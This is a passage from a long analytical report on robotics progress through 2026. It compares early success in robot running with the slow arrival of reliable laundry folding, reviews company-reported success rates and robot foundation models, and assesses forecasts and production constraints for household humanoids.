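Robot hands are also hard to build. Brooks writes that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. Most factory robots still use two parallel jaws or suction cups. Trial and error on real machines wears them out, and someone has to reset the scene.

Safety limits where humanoids can work. They stay upright by quickly putting a lot of energy into their legs, and if they fall anyway, the moving limbs can injure someone. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. A large humanoid can be dangerous even if a small one seems harmless. If a robot doubles in every dimension, its mass increases eightfold, and so does the energy of a limb moving at the same speed. Its centre of mass also falls from twice the height, so the energy of the whole fall is 16 times as great. A commenter who seems to work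 for the maker of Digit, a walking warehouse robot, replied that industrial robots commonly work in areas closed to people, which solves the problem in warehouses but not in homes.

These problems delay products more than they explain the missed forecast. The 2016 laundry question was about what one well-funded lab could build, so the robot could have been expensive, bolted to the floor and fenced off. Running robots are also expensive and dangerous, but they still arrived early.

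### Which cause explains both results?

| Cause | Explains early running? | Explains late folding? |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate simulation for running but not for cloth | Yes | Yes |
| Shortage of recorded movements | Only because simulation makes them unnecessary | Yes |
| Differences between robot bodies | Only because retraining in simulation is cheap | Partly |
| Lack of touch | Partly: a runner can manage by sensing its own body | Little for T-shirts, more for buttons |
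| Errors over many steps | No | Yes, where recovery is difficult |
| Cost, wear and safety | No | Little for the forecast, more for products |

The main reason is that simulation works better for running than for folding. A robot learning to run in simulation can practice as much as it needs, get a score at every step and learn from every fall. Folding robots lack these advantages, so the shortage of data, the differences between robot bodies and the difficulty of recovering from mistakes affect them much more.

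It may also explain why laundry robots are slow, which matters because the 2016 question required human speed. Goldberg notes that operators who teach a robot by remote control have to choose each of its movements painstakingly. A robot that imitates them will tend to copy their pace. A robot learning to run in a simulator instead earns points for matching the speed its trainers set, even if no person could run that fast.

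If contact makes a task hard to simulate, flight should be easy to simulate, because drones touch nothing in the air. Both Goldberg and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* count flight among the successes of simulation. Robots have also learned assembly tasks in simulation, which fits this explanation less well because assembly involves a lot of contact. But the parts are usually rigid, and engineers can measure them in advance, which nobody can do for a basket of crumpled laundry.

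## What can robots do at the end of 2026?

The best robots can now repeat a rehearsed handling task for hours and succeed about 99% of the time, though they are usually slower than a person. In unfamiliar homes, success rates range from 99% for one chore to 56% for a mixture of chores. Since September, general language models have become the highest-rated robot controllers on some tests, but they can take minutes to do what a person does in seconds. Robot companies measured most of these success rates themselves, and some don't report the number of attempts or the speed.

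### Folding laundry

In October 2022, the fastest folding robot could fold 30 to 40 garments an hour (Michigan Public, 2022), which was probably still slower than a person.

In spring 2025 the Californian startup Dyna Robotics had a pair of fixed robot arms fold napkins for 24 hours. According to *Dyna Robotics unveils ‘breakthrough in robust, real-world embodied AI’* (Allinson, 2025), they folded more than 700 to restaurant standards, with over 99.4% success and no human help, at 60% of human speed. That is about 29 napkins an hour, so the advance since 2022 was more in endurance than in speed. The 60% figure is also generous to the arms, since it implies that a person takes 74 seconds to fold a napkin.

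Gobano's towel robot had an equally repetitive job. It worked at 68% of human pace, so its 18-hour shift equaled about 12 hours of steady human work, and it failed about once in 200 attempts. DeGeurin reports that the company claims the robot can notice and correct a mistake without a human minder.

Some industrial laundries already have a faster solution. IFR's *Intelligent robots for commercial laundries* (2023) describes a purpose-built robot from the German startup Sewts that loads towels and sheets into ordinary folding machines. A Bavarian laundry has used it since November 2022. The robot handles 500 to 600 items an hour, or one every six or seven seconds, but it can't fold a shirt.

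The American startup Sunday, which previewed its ACT-2 model in July 2026, tested laundry folding with the widest variety of clothes and rooms. The company reports 99.1% success in homes the model had not seen, with no extra training for each home. humanoid.guide lists the difficulties Sunday added: clothes started in piles, in baskets or on the floor, some trousers were inside out, sizes ran from baby clothes to 8XL shirts, testers knocked garments to the ground in the middle of a fold, and a child came in to play beside the robot.

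Sunday also reports that its robot worked without remote control for 99.8% of task time, across 20 homes and 1,860 garments. This figure doesn't measure success, because a robot can fold a shirt badly without remote control. Even with a 99.1% success rate, if that rate applies to each garment separately, about one in four baskets of 30 garments would contain at least one failure for the owner to fix.

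| Robot | Task and setting | Amount | Success | Speed against a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna, 2025 | Napkins, fixed arms | Over 700 in 24 hours | Over 99.4% | 60% |
| Gobano, 2026 | White towels, industrial laundry | One 18-hour shift | 99.5% | 68% |
| Generalist, 2026 | T-shirts, demonstration | 86 in a row | 99% on average over six tasks | – |
| Sunday, 2026 | Mixed clothes, unfamiliar homes | 20 homes, 1,860 garments for the remote-control figure | 99.1% | – |

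The companies supplied all of these figures. If they are right, one robot can fold a single kind of item at two-thirds of human speed, and another can handle almost anything in the basket. The standard in the 2016 survey was a robot that folds as well and as fast as a shop worker, and Sunday's success rate doesn't measure speed.

### From a camera image to a movement

Many of the new robots use a vision-language-action model, a robot foundation model that takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Google introduced the first one, RT-2, in July 2023. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, explains how it worked:

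1. Google's software sent the model a picture from the robot's camera and a question, such as what the robot should do to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift.
2. The model answered with a string of numbers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217".
3. The robot read 128, 91 and 241 as a position for its gripper in three dimensions, 5, 101 and 127 as the angles at which to hold it, and 217 as how far to open it. (The first number indicates whether the task is finished.)
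4. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the software asked again. A simple task could take dozens of rounds.

RT-2 began as a model that Google had trained on text and images from the internet. To train it to control robots, workers remotely operated 13 robots in three test kitchens for 17 months and recorded more than 130,000 tasks. When told to move a can to Taylor Swift, the robot put it beside the right photograph, although she appeared in none of the recordings. The model had learned to recognize her from internet data and combined this with a movement it had learned from the recordings.

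The largest version of RT-2 was slow. It ran on four AI chips outside the robot and could give only one to three commands a second, according to *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026). Later models reduce this problem by planning a short series of movements at once. Physical Intelligence, which several former Google roboticists founded, built its first model, π0, to produce 50 steps at a time.

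### Does more data make better robots?

Generalist AI makes the strongest commercial claim that robot models improve predictably with scale, as language models do. It says its GEN-0 model, released in late 2025, showed that scaling laws exist in robotics, and that every task it tracked without special training improved together as the model grew. GEN-1 followed in April 2026. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) gives the company's average success rates on six tasks:

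| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| On the task only | 19% |
| GEN-0, then the task | 64% |
| GEN-1, then the task | 99% |

GEN-1 needed about one hour of robot data for each task. Its earlier training used no robot data, only the recordings from hand-worn pincers. General experience of handling objects therefore seems to help a robot a great deal, even when the experience comes from a different body.

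The three figures do not establish a scaling law, however, because Generalist did more than increase the data and computing for GEN-1. It also improved its algorithms, let the robots learn from their own attempts, and added human guidance. The success rates do not show how much each change contributed.

Zheng and colleagues found better evidence by training models on human video. Each doubling of the hours of video lowered the model's loss by about the same amount, and models with lower loss did better on a real robot. This scaling law covers only a small range of data compared with those for language models.

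Generalist also reported how long its robots worked without a failure or any human help. They packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row, serviced robot vacuum cleaners and folded boxes more than 200 times each, packed phones more than 100 times and folded T-shirts 86 times. They also sorted car parts for over an hour. The longer runs are stronger evidence of reliability. A robot with a true success rate of 99% would fold 86 shirts in a row 42% of the time, and the run rules out only rates below about 96.6% (with 95% confidence). The same robot would have almost no chance of packing 1,800 blocks in a row, so GEN-1 must be far more reliable than 99% at that task. These estimates assume that the company didn't choose its best run.

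The robots also became faster. GEN-1 assembles a box in 12.1 seconds, whereas GEN-0 and π0 both took about 34. Generalist is comparing GEN-1 with other robots, not people. The company says GEN-1 can't do every task, and some jobs need a success rate above 99% before a robot is useful.

### Robots in laundromats, warehouses and car factories

Robots face messier work with customers than in demonstrations. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two companies that run its models on their own robots. One is Weave, whose robots fold customers' clothes at a San Francisco laundromat. Remote staff step in when a fold isn't good enough. Weave found that the newer π0.6 model worked alone for a larger share of the time than π0.5. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to the model's general training, repeated failures to grasp fell by 42% and interventions per load fell by half.

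The other company, Ultra, packs online orders in warehouses. It filmed a robot working a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, as in Weave's figures, an eight-hour shift would need about 17 minutes of human help. One remote worker could then look after many robots, provided they didn't all need help at once. Ultra also reports that each generation from π0 to π0.6 was clearly more reliable and got more done. Both companies sell robots that depend on these models, so they aren't neutral judges, but they have paying customers who would notice poor work.

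Dyna's newer Taku robot has less evidence behind it. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) repeats the company's statement that hotels, restaurants and laundromats already use its technology, but gives no measurements.

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquid with a pipette. Depending on the type of task, success rates rose by 30% to 100% relative to the previous model, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives three examples:

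| Task | Previous model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

These are large gains for one generation, but a robot that fails to sweep up a mess half the time isn't much help.

DeepMind also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. An Apptronik humanoid took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into the right containers. A separate model kept track of the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%.

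凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long they lasted or the speed of the line. The number of trials affects how precisely we can estimate the robot's success rate. If it succeeded 24 times out of 25, its true success rate could be from about 80% to nearly 100%. If it succeeded 960 times out of 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%. A robot that handled one bracket a minute with a 96% success rate would make a mistake every 25 minutes on average, and someone on the production line would have to catch it.

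### Unfamiliar homes

When a robot enters a new home, the objects, furniture and lighting all differ at once. Hart (2026) reports in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* that the startup Figure's Helix 2.5 model succeeded at 56% of tasks across 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026. It succeeded 67% of the time at making beds but only 40% at tidying toys.

Sunday's 99.1% is for a single chore that the company had worked hard to perfect, which makes Figure's result look far worse by comparison. Sunday says its earlier ACT-1 model, from November 2025, could also find matching socks in a pile and ball them up, and make espresso on an ordinary machine. It says ACT-2 can learn a new behaviour from one example and then use it in other homes. If outside testers confirm that, it will matter more than the laundry result, because a household has too many chores for a company to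 spend months on each.

In May 2026, Gatsby began offering cleaning by humanoid robots in San Francisco for $150 an apartment. Humanoid workers are still rare, though. Hart cites the International Federation of Robotics, which counted only about 7,000 in industrial and professional use in 2025.

### Language models at the controls

Until recently, a language model could plan a robot's work but needed other software to move the arm. In 2022, Google's SayCan system used a language model to break a job into steps, such as fetching a rag and going to the spill. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, can choose the gripper's positions itself. An OpenAI employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. Williams reports that it was briefly the top-rated controller on RoboDojo, a robot benchmark, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5.

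Astra is much better at choosing where to move than at delicate contact. 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes tests in which it put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. It is also slow. When it tried to control a four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second, the robot ran for only five seconds.

The data-labelling company Toloka compared Astra with conventional software on a real two-armed robot (Toropov, 2026, *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*). In the harder of its two object-selection tests, Astra succeeded 90% of the time and the conventional software 30%. Each attempt cost about $5. When Astra had to pick from a set of prepared movements using text descriptions, it succeeded only 25% of the time, even on the easier test.

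Prepared movements worked better when the model could also see the room and the result of each action. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave Astra a memory of the room and a library of skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. In a kitchen it had not seen before, Astra directed a humanoid to gather coffee bags, throw away spoiled milk and fetch medicine that was out of view. The tasks were new but consisted of movements already in the library.

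*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) is the broadest test of language models as robot controllers. It had them control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, on ten tasks. Each model practised each task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, for a total of 100 scored attempts per model.

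| Model | Successes out of 100 | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine. Laundry takes less thought than the piano or abacus task, but handling cloth is harder than the simple movements of rigid objects those tasks require. Since simulators model cloth poorly, the laundry result may not carry over exactly to a real robot.

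A second simulated test had similar results. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four leading language models beat dedicated robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a dedicated model called Paimon at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the testers told it to use the handles. The language models were also very slow. In one series of trials, a task took 32.5 minutes on average, and 58 minutes when the testers did not tell them how far each movement had missed its target.

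Progress in language therefore carries over to robots, though not equally to all tasks. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, compared 21 language models in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Models that were better at programming were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 control robots much better than their programming scores predict. Playground believes the developers trained these two models specifically for robots. If so, some of the recent gain comes from ordinary robotics research at language-model companies.

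Robotics researchers disagree about how far this will go. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model might both reason and control movement well. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted that Astra would take over robotics. Shen said it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on a robot, so the robot would still need a small model of its own in case the internet connection failed.

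### Is the gap with language closing?

The answer depends on how unfamiliar the work is. A success rate usually describes one of four situations, and companies don't always make clear which:

| What is new to the robot | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | Generalist's block packing | Over 1,800 in a row |
| The objects | Ultra's packing of customers' orders | 96.4% autonomy over a shift |
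| The home | Sunday's laundry; Figure's mixed chores | 99.1%; 56% |
| The task | GPT-6 Astra with a block and bowl; with a puzzle piece | 19 of 20; 2 of 20 |

In the first situation, robots are nearly as reliable as people, though often slower. In the last, they are far behind language models, which can write a program or a proof that nobody has asked for before.

Playground's index of robot benchmarks suggests that progress has sped up. It rates models so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark:

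Odds = 10^(lead/400)

GPT-6.2 Astra leads π0, the best model in October 2024, by about 800 points, so its odds of beating π0 are roughly 100 to 1. The leader's odds against π0 doubled about every five months over two years, but about every five weeks from September 2026. Most of the recent jump came from the two language models, while dedicated robot models stayed on the slower trend. Across five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months.

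The best language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo's tests with real robots. A robot can have odds of 100 to 1 against a weak opponent and still fail at most tasks. Counting failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing, which works out to about three minutes and $11.50 per attempt. A person paid $20 an hour would cost $10 for the same half hour.

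Outsiders can test π0, which its developers have released, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which they can rent. But the 99% figures for laundry and packing come from the companies that built the systems, and each company chose its own tasks, objects and definition of success. A fair comparison would have all these systems fold the same unfamiliar clothes in the same homes, with outside testers counting the failures and timing the work.

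Present evidence suggests that robots are improving faster than they did in 2024 or 2025. The gap between robots and language models is narrowing for rehearsed tasks and for tasks that need more planning than touch, but it is still very large for unfamiliar work with cloth, dishes or tight-fitting parts. The fastest gains cover only three months and depend mainly on two language models that still take minutes to do what people do by hand in seconds.

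## When should we now expect capable general-purpose robots?

Recent forecasts specifically of a reliable household robot put it around 2030 or soon after, while Brooks and other sceptics expect a much longer wait. If we correct for past errors, the mid-2030s look like a better central guess, with a wide range on both sides. Many of the dates in the news come from forecasts of something else, such as AI that can do office work or the number of humanoids that companies will sell.

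### What does the main expert panel expect?

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed several hundred AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) as 2050, and the superforecasters' as 2047. The experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

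A system could meet the panel's definition without being able to handle physical objects, so these dates do not directly forecast capable robots. The definition requires a system on sale that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The date of 2050 also assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts gave this an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is closer to 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it reaches 50% in about 2057.

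LEAP has asked about household robots as well, but only as part of a larger question. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe three scenarios for the end of 2030:

| Scenario | What household robots can do | Average expert answer |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional human guidance | 28% |
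| Moderate | Do the same in any American home, as fast and reliably as most people, without guidance | 49% |
| Rapid | Work in any home in the world, fix the plumbing, and outperform most people | 23% |

Each expert estimated what share of the panel would pick that scenario in 2030 as the best match, so the percentages are not probabilities. Someone who was certain that "moderate" would narrowly win could have answered 49%. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording after readers pointed this out.

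The scenarios also combine robots with novels, songs and software, so a panelist might choose "moderate" because they expect AI to write good novels. Even the slow scenario includes a robot that can load a dishwasher, so a panelist who expects less than that has no option to choose.

### Forecasts about robots themselves

Forecasting sites have more specific questions. Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale to the general public* (2024) is about a robot that can change a baby's nappy, and its page lists forecasts for two related questions. Metaculus also runs a robotics series with Epoch AI. The play-money market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?* requires a robot that does household chores very reliably, but the robot does not have to be on sale.

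| Forecast | Made in | Median date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| A machine matches a kindergartner at building with LEGO (Metaculus) | October 2025 | March 2027 |
| Someone develops a reliable, general household robot (Metaculus) | October 2025 | August 2032 |
| The same, before 2030 (play-money market) | December 2025 | 49% |
| General-purpose robots build a small house on their own (Metaculus) | December 2026 | August 2032 |
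| A robot that can safely change a nappy goes on sale (Metaculus) | October 2025 | July 2041 |

Forecasters expect robots to build houses nine years before they can change nappies, which seems odd. This may be partly because the nappy question requires a robot that is on sale, and no company will sell one that occasionally hurts a baby. But fewer than 20 people answered each of these two questions. The household-robot forecast had 53 participants and a range from April 2029 to June 2038.

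Forecasts about price have moved differently from those about ability. The play-money market stood at 67% in January 2025, so traders lost confidence over the year. On Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks*, forecasters raised the chance that a robot able to learn tasks from video would cost under $20,000 from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in mid-2026. Many robots, including some humanoids, already cost less than that, and the question's title doesn't specify how well the robot must do the tasks.

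In 2025, Brooks made new predictions for the ten years to 1 January 2036. He expects the dexterity of robots in use to "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond that date. He also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous to work close to people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems. The dexterity prediction is hard to score because Brooks adds that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic.

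In 2018 Brooks predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, would not be on sale before 2030, or affordable before 2035. Brooks now thinks even those dates may be too early, because companies film their demonstrations in tidy sets with wide walkways. Sunday's and Figure's tests in unfamiliar homes are some evidence against this view, but the robots in them folded laundry, which doesn't require climbing stairs.

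Robot makers disagree. Brooks cites one chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs the laundry-robot company Weave, has compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer. In 2024, according to a commenter on Metaculus, Elon Musk planned for Tesla to use its humanoids internally by 2025 and mass-produce them for other companies from 2026.

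### When can we extend a trend?

Erdil distinguishes two ways of forecasting AI. The first extends the trend in what AI can already do, which works fairly well once a system has some minimal competence at a task. The second estimates how hard a task is from how much computing the brain uses for it, what data is available and how hard it is to check attempts. Erdil prefers the second for tasks AI can't yet do, because extending a straight line through scores close to zero can put success centuries away.

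Trend-based forecasts have missed whole abilities. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human abilities in the previous 20 years, and from their answers he extrapolated that the rest would take a century or more. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and could not do, which left out programming, mathematics and answering questions.

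Erdil uses the other method to make a rough estimate for human-level AI:

1. The brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds. Training a system with human abilities should therefore need no more than about 10²⁴ operations, an amount that leading companies passed around 2023.
2. Companies still lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution can't have used more than about 10⁴⁵ operations to find one, and AI developers had used at most about 10³⁰.
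3. Suppose the discovery is equally likely at each of the 15 tenfold steps between those figures. If total computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three steps, which gives a chance of 3/15, or 20%.
4. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

The estimate also assumes that AI has as much training data as a person gets in a lifetime. By that measure, Generalist's 57 years of recordings may be enough for robots, although pincers record much less than a hand feels.

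When Erdil wrote in March 2025, robotics had no trend useful for forecasting. Some manipulation tasks now have one, but others still don't. Roboticists told Epoch AI that warehouse robots pick and move goods with over 99% reliability. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims that humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability and at human speed. Forecasters can extend trends for tasks like these and for folding laundry.

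Forecasters can't extrapolate from a trend for furniture assembly. In the closest demonstration Epoch AI found, a robot at Berkeley held one type of plank in place while a person did all the screwing. No robot had tried to connect the cables inside a PC case or cook a complete recipe such as pasta. A trend has only recently begun to emerge for mixed household chores, and a 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes provides a starting point but doesn't show how fast robots are improving.

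### Do past misses justify later dates?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, debate when AI could run an industrial economy without people. Lee thinks physical technology always takes longer than expected. Six years earlier, he had written about Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed to work well and looked ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major breakthrough.

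Lee's broader argument is that robots must be reliable and not need constant repair. It was hard to predict how long driverless cars would take to go from handling 99% of situations to 99.99%. A robot that goes back to the factory every week because an elbow motor wears out isn't worth buying, however clever it is. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype with human abilities and 100 million or more affordable robots.

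Brooks similarly estimates that a research idea typically takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. By his estimate, software then often takes another 20 years to spread, and hardware takes longer.

This is a strong case against early mass adoption, but it is weaker evidence about when a robot will first be able to do the work. Starship's robot, for example, could deliver lunch from the start. Capability forecasts have a more mixed record, since robots ran earlier than forecast and a San Francisco taxi service arrived about eight years before Brooks's earliest date. The case for later dates would look much weaker if, by 2028 or so, outside testers found that one robot could reliably do a range of chores in unfamiliar homes.

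### Was general learning the missing ingredient?

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks humanoid robots are not very useful today mainly because of their "brains" rather than their bodies. Developers automated easy mental tasks such as arithmetic and chess one at a time. Models then learned to code, converse, write essays and answer history questions "all in a mush", once developers trained them on a very broad range of text. Cotra expects physical work to follow the same pattern, with specialised machines first and general-purpose robots later.

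If that is right, the forecasting errors since 2016 are little help in estimating how much longer we will wait for capable general-purpose robots. The forecasters were wrong about when general learning would arrive, and it has now arrived. The best evidence is that GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data per task, and that language models have topped some robot benchmarks.

Brooks complains that companies use remote human operators whenever they demonstrate manipulation in person, but this unintentionally supports Cotra. If a person can do a chore through a robot's cameras and grippers, the body must be good enough for that chore, and the robot only lacks a good controller. Remote operators are slow, though, so the body may still limit speed. If skilled operators can't fasten a shirt button through the robot at all, better learning won't enable the robot to do it either.

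Cotra's view would be doubtful if training robot models on ten times as much data hardly raised their success rate in unfamiliar homes. The 2026 tests support the view for recognising objects and planning, where language models transfer well to robots, but much less for handling cloth and tight-fitting parts.

### Could AI researchers speed up robotics?

Much of robotics research is software, and AI systems that can prove famous conjectures may soon do a lot of it. A fast, accurate simulator for cloth would be especially valuable, because robots could then practise folding in simulation as easily as they now practise running. AI systems could also design rewards, find faults in training data and test thousands of controllers in simulation.

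This makes the LEAP panel's AGI date indirectly relevant, since the panel's definition of AGI covers the desk work of robotics engineers. That date may be too late. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

AI can't speed up every part of robot development. Someone still has to measure how real fabric slides, wait for robot fingers to wear out, and watch robots in real homes long enough to see rare failures. If a ten-year project includes four years of such tests, it would still take four years even if the software work were instant.

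So far there is little sign that automated research has made robots improve faster. In Playground's index, dedicated robot models have stayed on their slower trend. If AI took over most robotics software work and that trend had not steepened two or three years later, physical testing would probably be the limit on progress.

### Correcting by type of task

A forecaster could correct today's dates by comparing how long people waited for past milestones with how long they expected to wait. These are the three physical milestones from 2016:

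| Milestone | Type | Expected wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win a 5 km race | Locomotion | 11.8 years | 9.8 years | 0.8 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | Open-ended manipulation | 8.4 years | Over 10.4 years | Over 1.2 |
| Fold laundry | Open-ended manipulation | 5.6 years | Over 10.4 years | Over 1.9 |

The same correction doesn't suit every robot forecast. Multiplying the running forecast by 1.9, the correction for laundry, would have put a robot's win in the race in late 2038, more than 12 years after one ran fast enough.

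There is no reason to move the forecast dates for locomotion later. One early success doesn't justify moving them earlier, except where a simulator is known to be accurate.

For repeated manipulation, it makes sense to extrapolate from measured speeds and success rates. The best speed for folding one kind of item rose from 60% of human pace in spring 2025 to 68% in 2026. At that rate, it would reach human pace in about 2030. This is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different companies and items, and GEN-1's much faster box assembly suggests that speed can also improve suddenly.

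Forecast dates for open-ended manipulation should be later and less certain. Metaculus forecasters expected a household robot by August 2032, 6.8 years after the forecast. Multiplying that wait by 1.9 gives 12.9 years, or late 2038. But the ratio comes from AI researchers' forecasts for a single task, made before robot foundation models existed, and regular forecasters have no clear record of optimism about robots. Giving the correction half its weight means multiplying by the square root of 1.9, about 1.4, which moves the date to 2035. The same correction changes the range from 2029–2038 to roughly 2030–2043.

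Giving the correction half weight is a judgement. Someone impressed by the progress since September 2026 might apply no correction, while someone who agrees with Brooks about hands might apply more than the full correction, because robots still haven't met the laundry standard.

### How fast could production grow?

How capable robots become is a separate question from how many are built. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, the forecaster Yann Rivière points out that eliminating 7 million jobs would take a lot of robots. Epoch AI's production estimates, which Rivière co-wrote, put 2025 output at about 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robot arms.

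Humanoid production doubled about every six months from 2022 to 2025. If output keeps doubling every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

Output = 16,000 × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Small changes in *d* have a huge effect by 2030, which is 60 months after 2025:

| Doubling time | Doublings by 2030 | Humanoids made in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 | 16.4 million |
| 9 months | 6.7 | 1.6 million |
| 12 months | 5 | 512,000 |

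Epoch AI doesn't trust the six-month trend because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, not useful work. Four-legged robots are a better guide. They have real customers in inspection and security, and their doubling time is ten months.

The supply of parts is another limit. A reducer is a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint, and a humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Typically six are of the planetary type, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year. Even if robot makers bought every one, they could build only 500,000 humanoids a year. Suppliers can expand, since reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, but this takes time. Robot makers also need time to build factories, which takes six to nine months in China at best and usually two years or more in the West.

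Epoch AI also considers what would happen if robots became so useful at the end of 2027 that demand was almost unlimited. It thinks that by the end of 2030 factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, that 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. These estimates don't account for robots helping to build other robots, which could speed up later growth.

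Sales forecasts vary far more than this:

- RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid Robots* (2025) expected companies to ship just over 40,000 humanoids in 2032. At a six-month doubling time, output would pass that in 2026, so this forecast was probably much too low.
- Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) had an estimate of 3.47 million for household work alone before 2031. At a nine-month doubling time, factories would make only about 2.7 million humanoids of all kinds from 2025 to 2030.
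- World Economic Forum's *Humanoid robots offer both disruption and promise. Here’s why* (2025) suggests that billions could be operating by 2040. Production would have to double about every 11 months for 15 years.
- Bank of America expects 3 billion by 2060, according to Fortune (2026). If each robot lasts ten years, production would have to double about every 2.2 years.

For comparison, launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, doubling about every 2.2 years. Brooks, who did not foresee this growth, calls it very fast for a complex technology. Bank of America's forecast would require the same growth rate for 35 years.

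The chief executive's claim about 10% of American households would require about 13 million robots. Even if production doubled every six months, factories worldwide would make only about 5.5 million humanoids from 2025 through 2029.

The hourly cost of a robot's work depends heavily on how long the robot lasts. Today's factory humanoid costs $35,000, according to Fortune. If it works 20 hours a day for three years, that price comes to $1.60 per hour of work, before power and repairs. If it wears out in three months, the figure is about $19 an hour, close to a person's wage.

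Better hands would make the shortage of parts worse. Tesla's current design has about 50 motorised joints per hand, and Epoch AI estimates that hands like these could triple the number of reducers in each robot. With today's supply of reducers, manufacturers could then build at most about 170,000 humanoids a year, down from 500,000. Warehouses and light manufacturing can often manage with simple grippers, so manufacturers may mass-produce limited robots years before they can mass-produce ones with good hands.

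## How far can AI speed up laboratory science without better robots?

Laboratory science requires both reasoning and physical work, so the gap between language models and robots limits how much AI can speed it up. A model can plan an experiment in minutes, but a person or machine still has to carry it out. Where bench work takes most of the time, faster reasoning alone gives only a modest speed-up. Laboratories can gain much more from existing machines, but only if they can arrange the work to suit those machines.

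### Where the time goes

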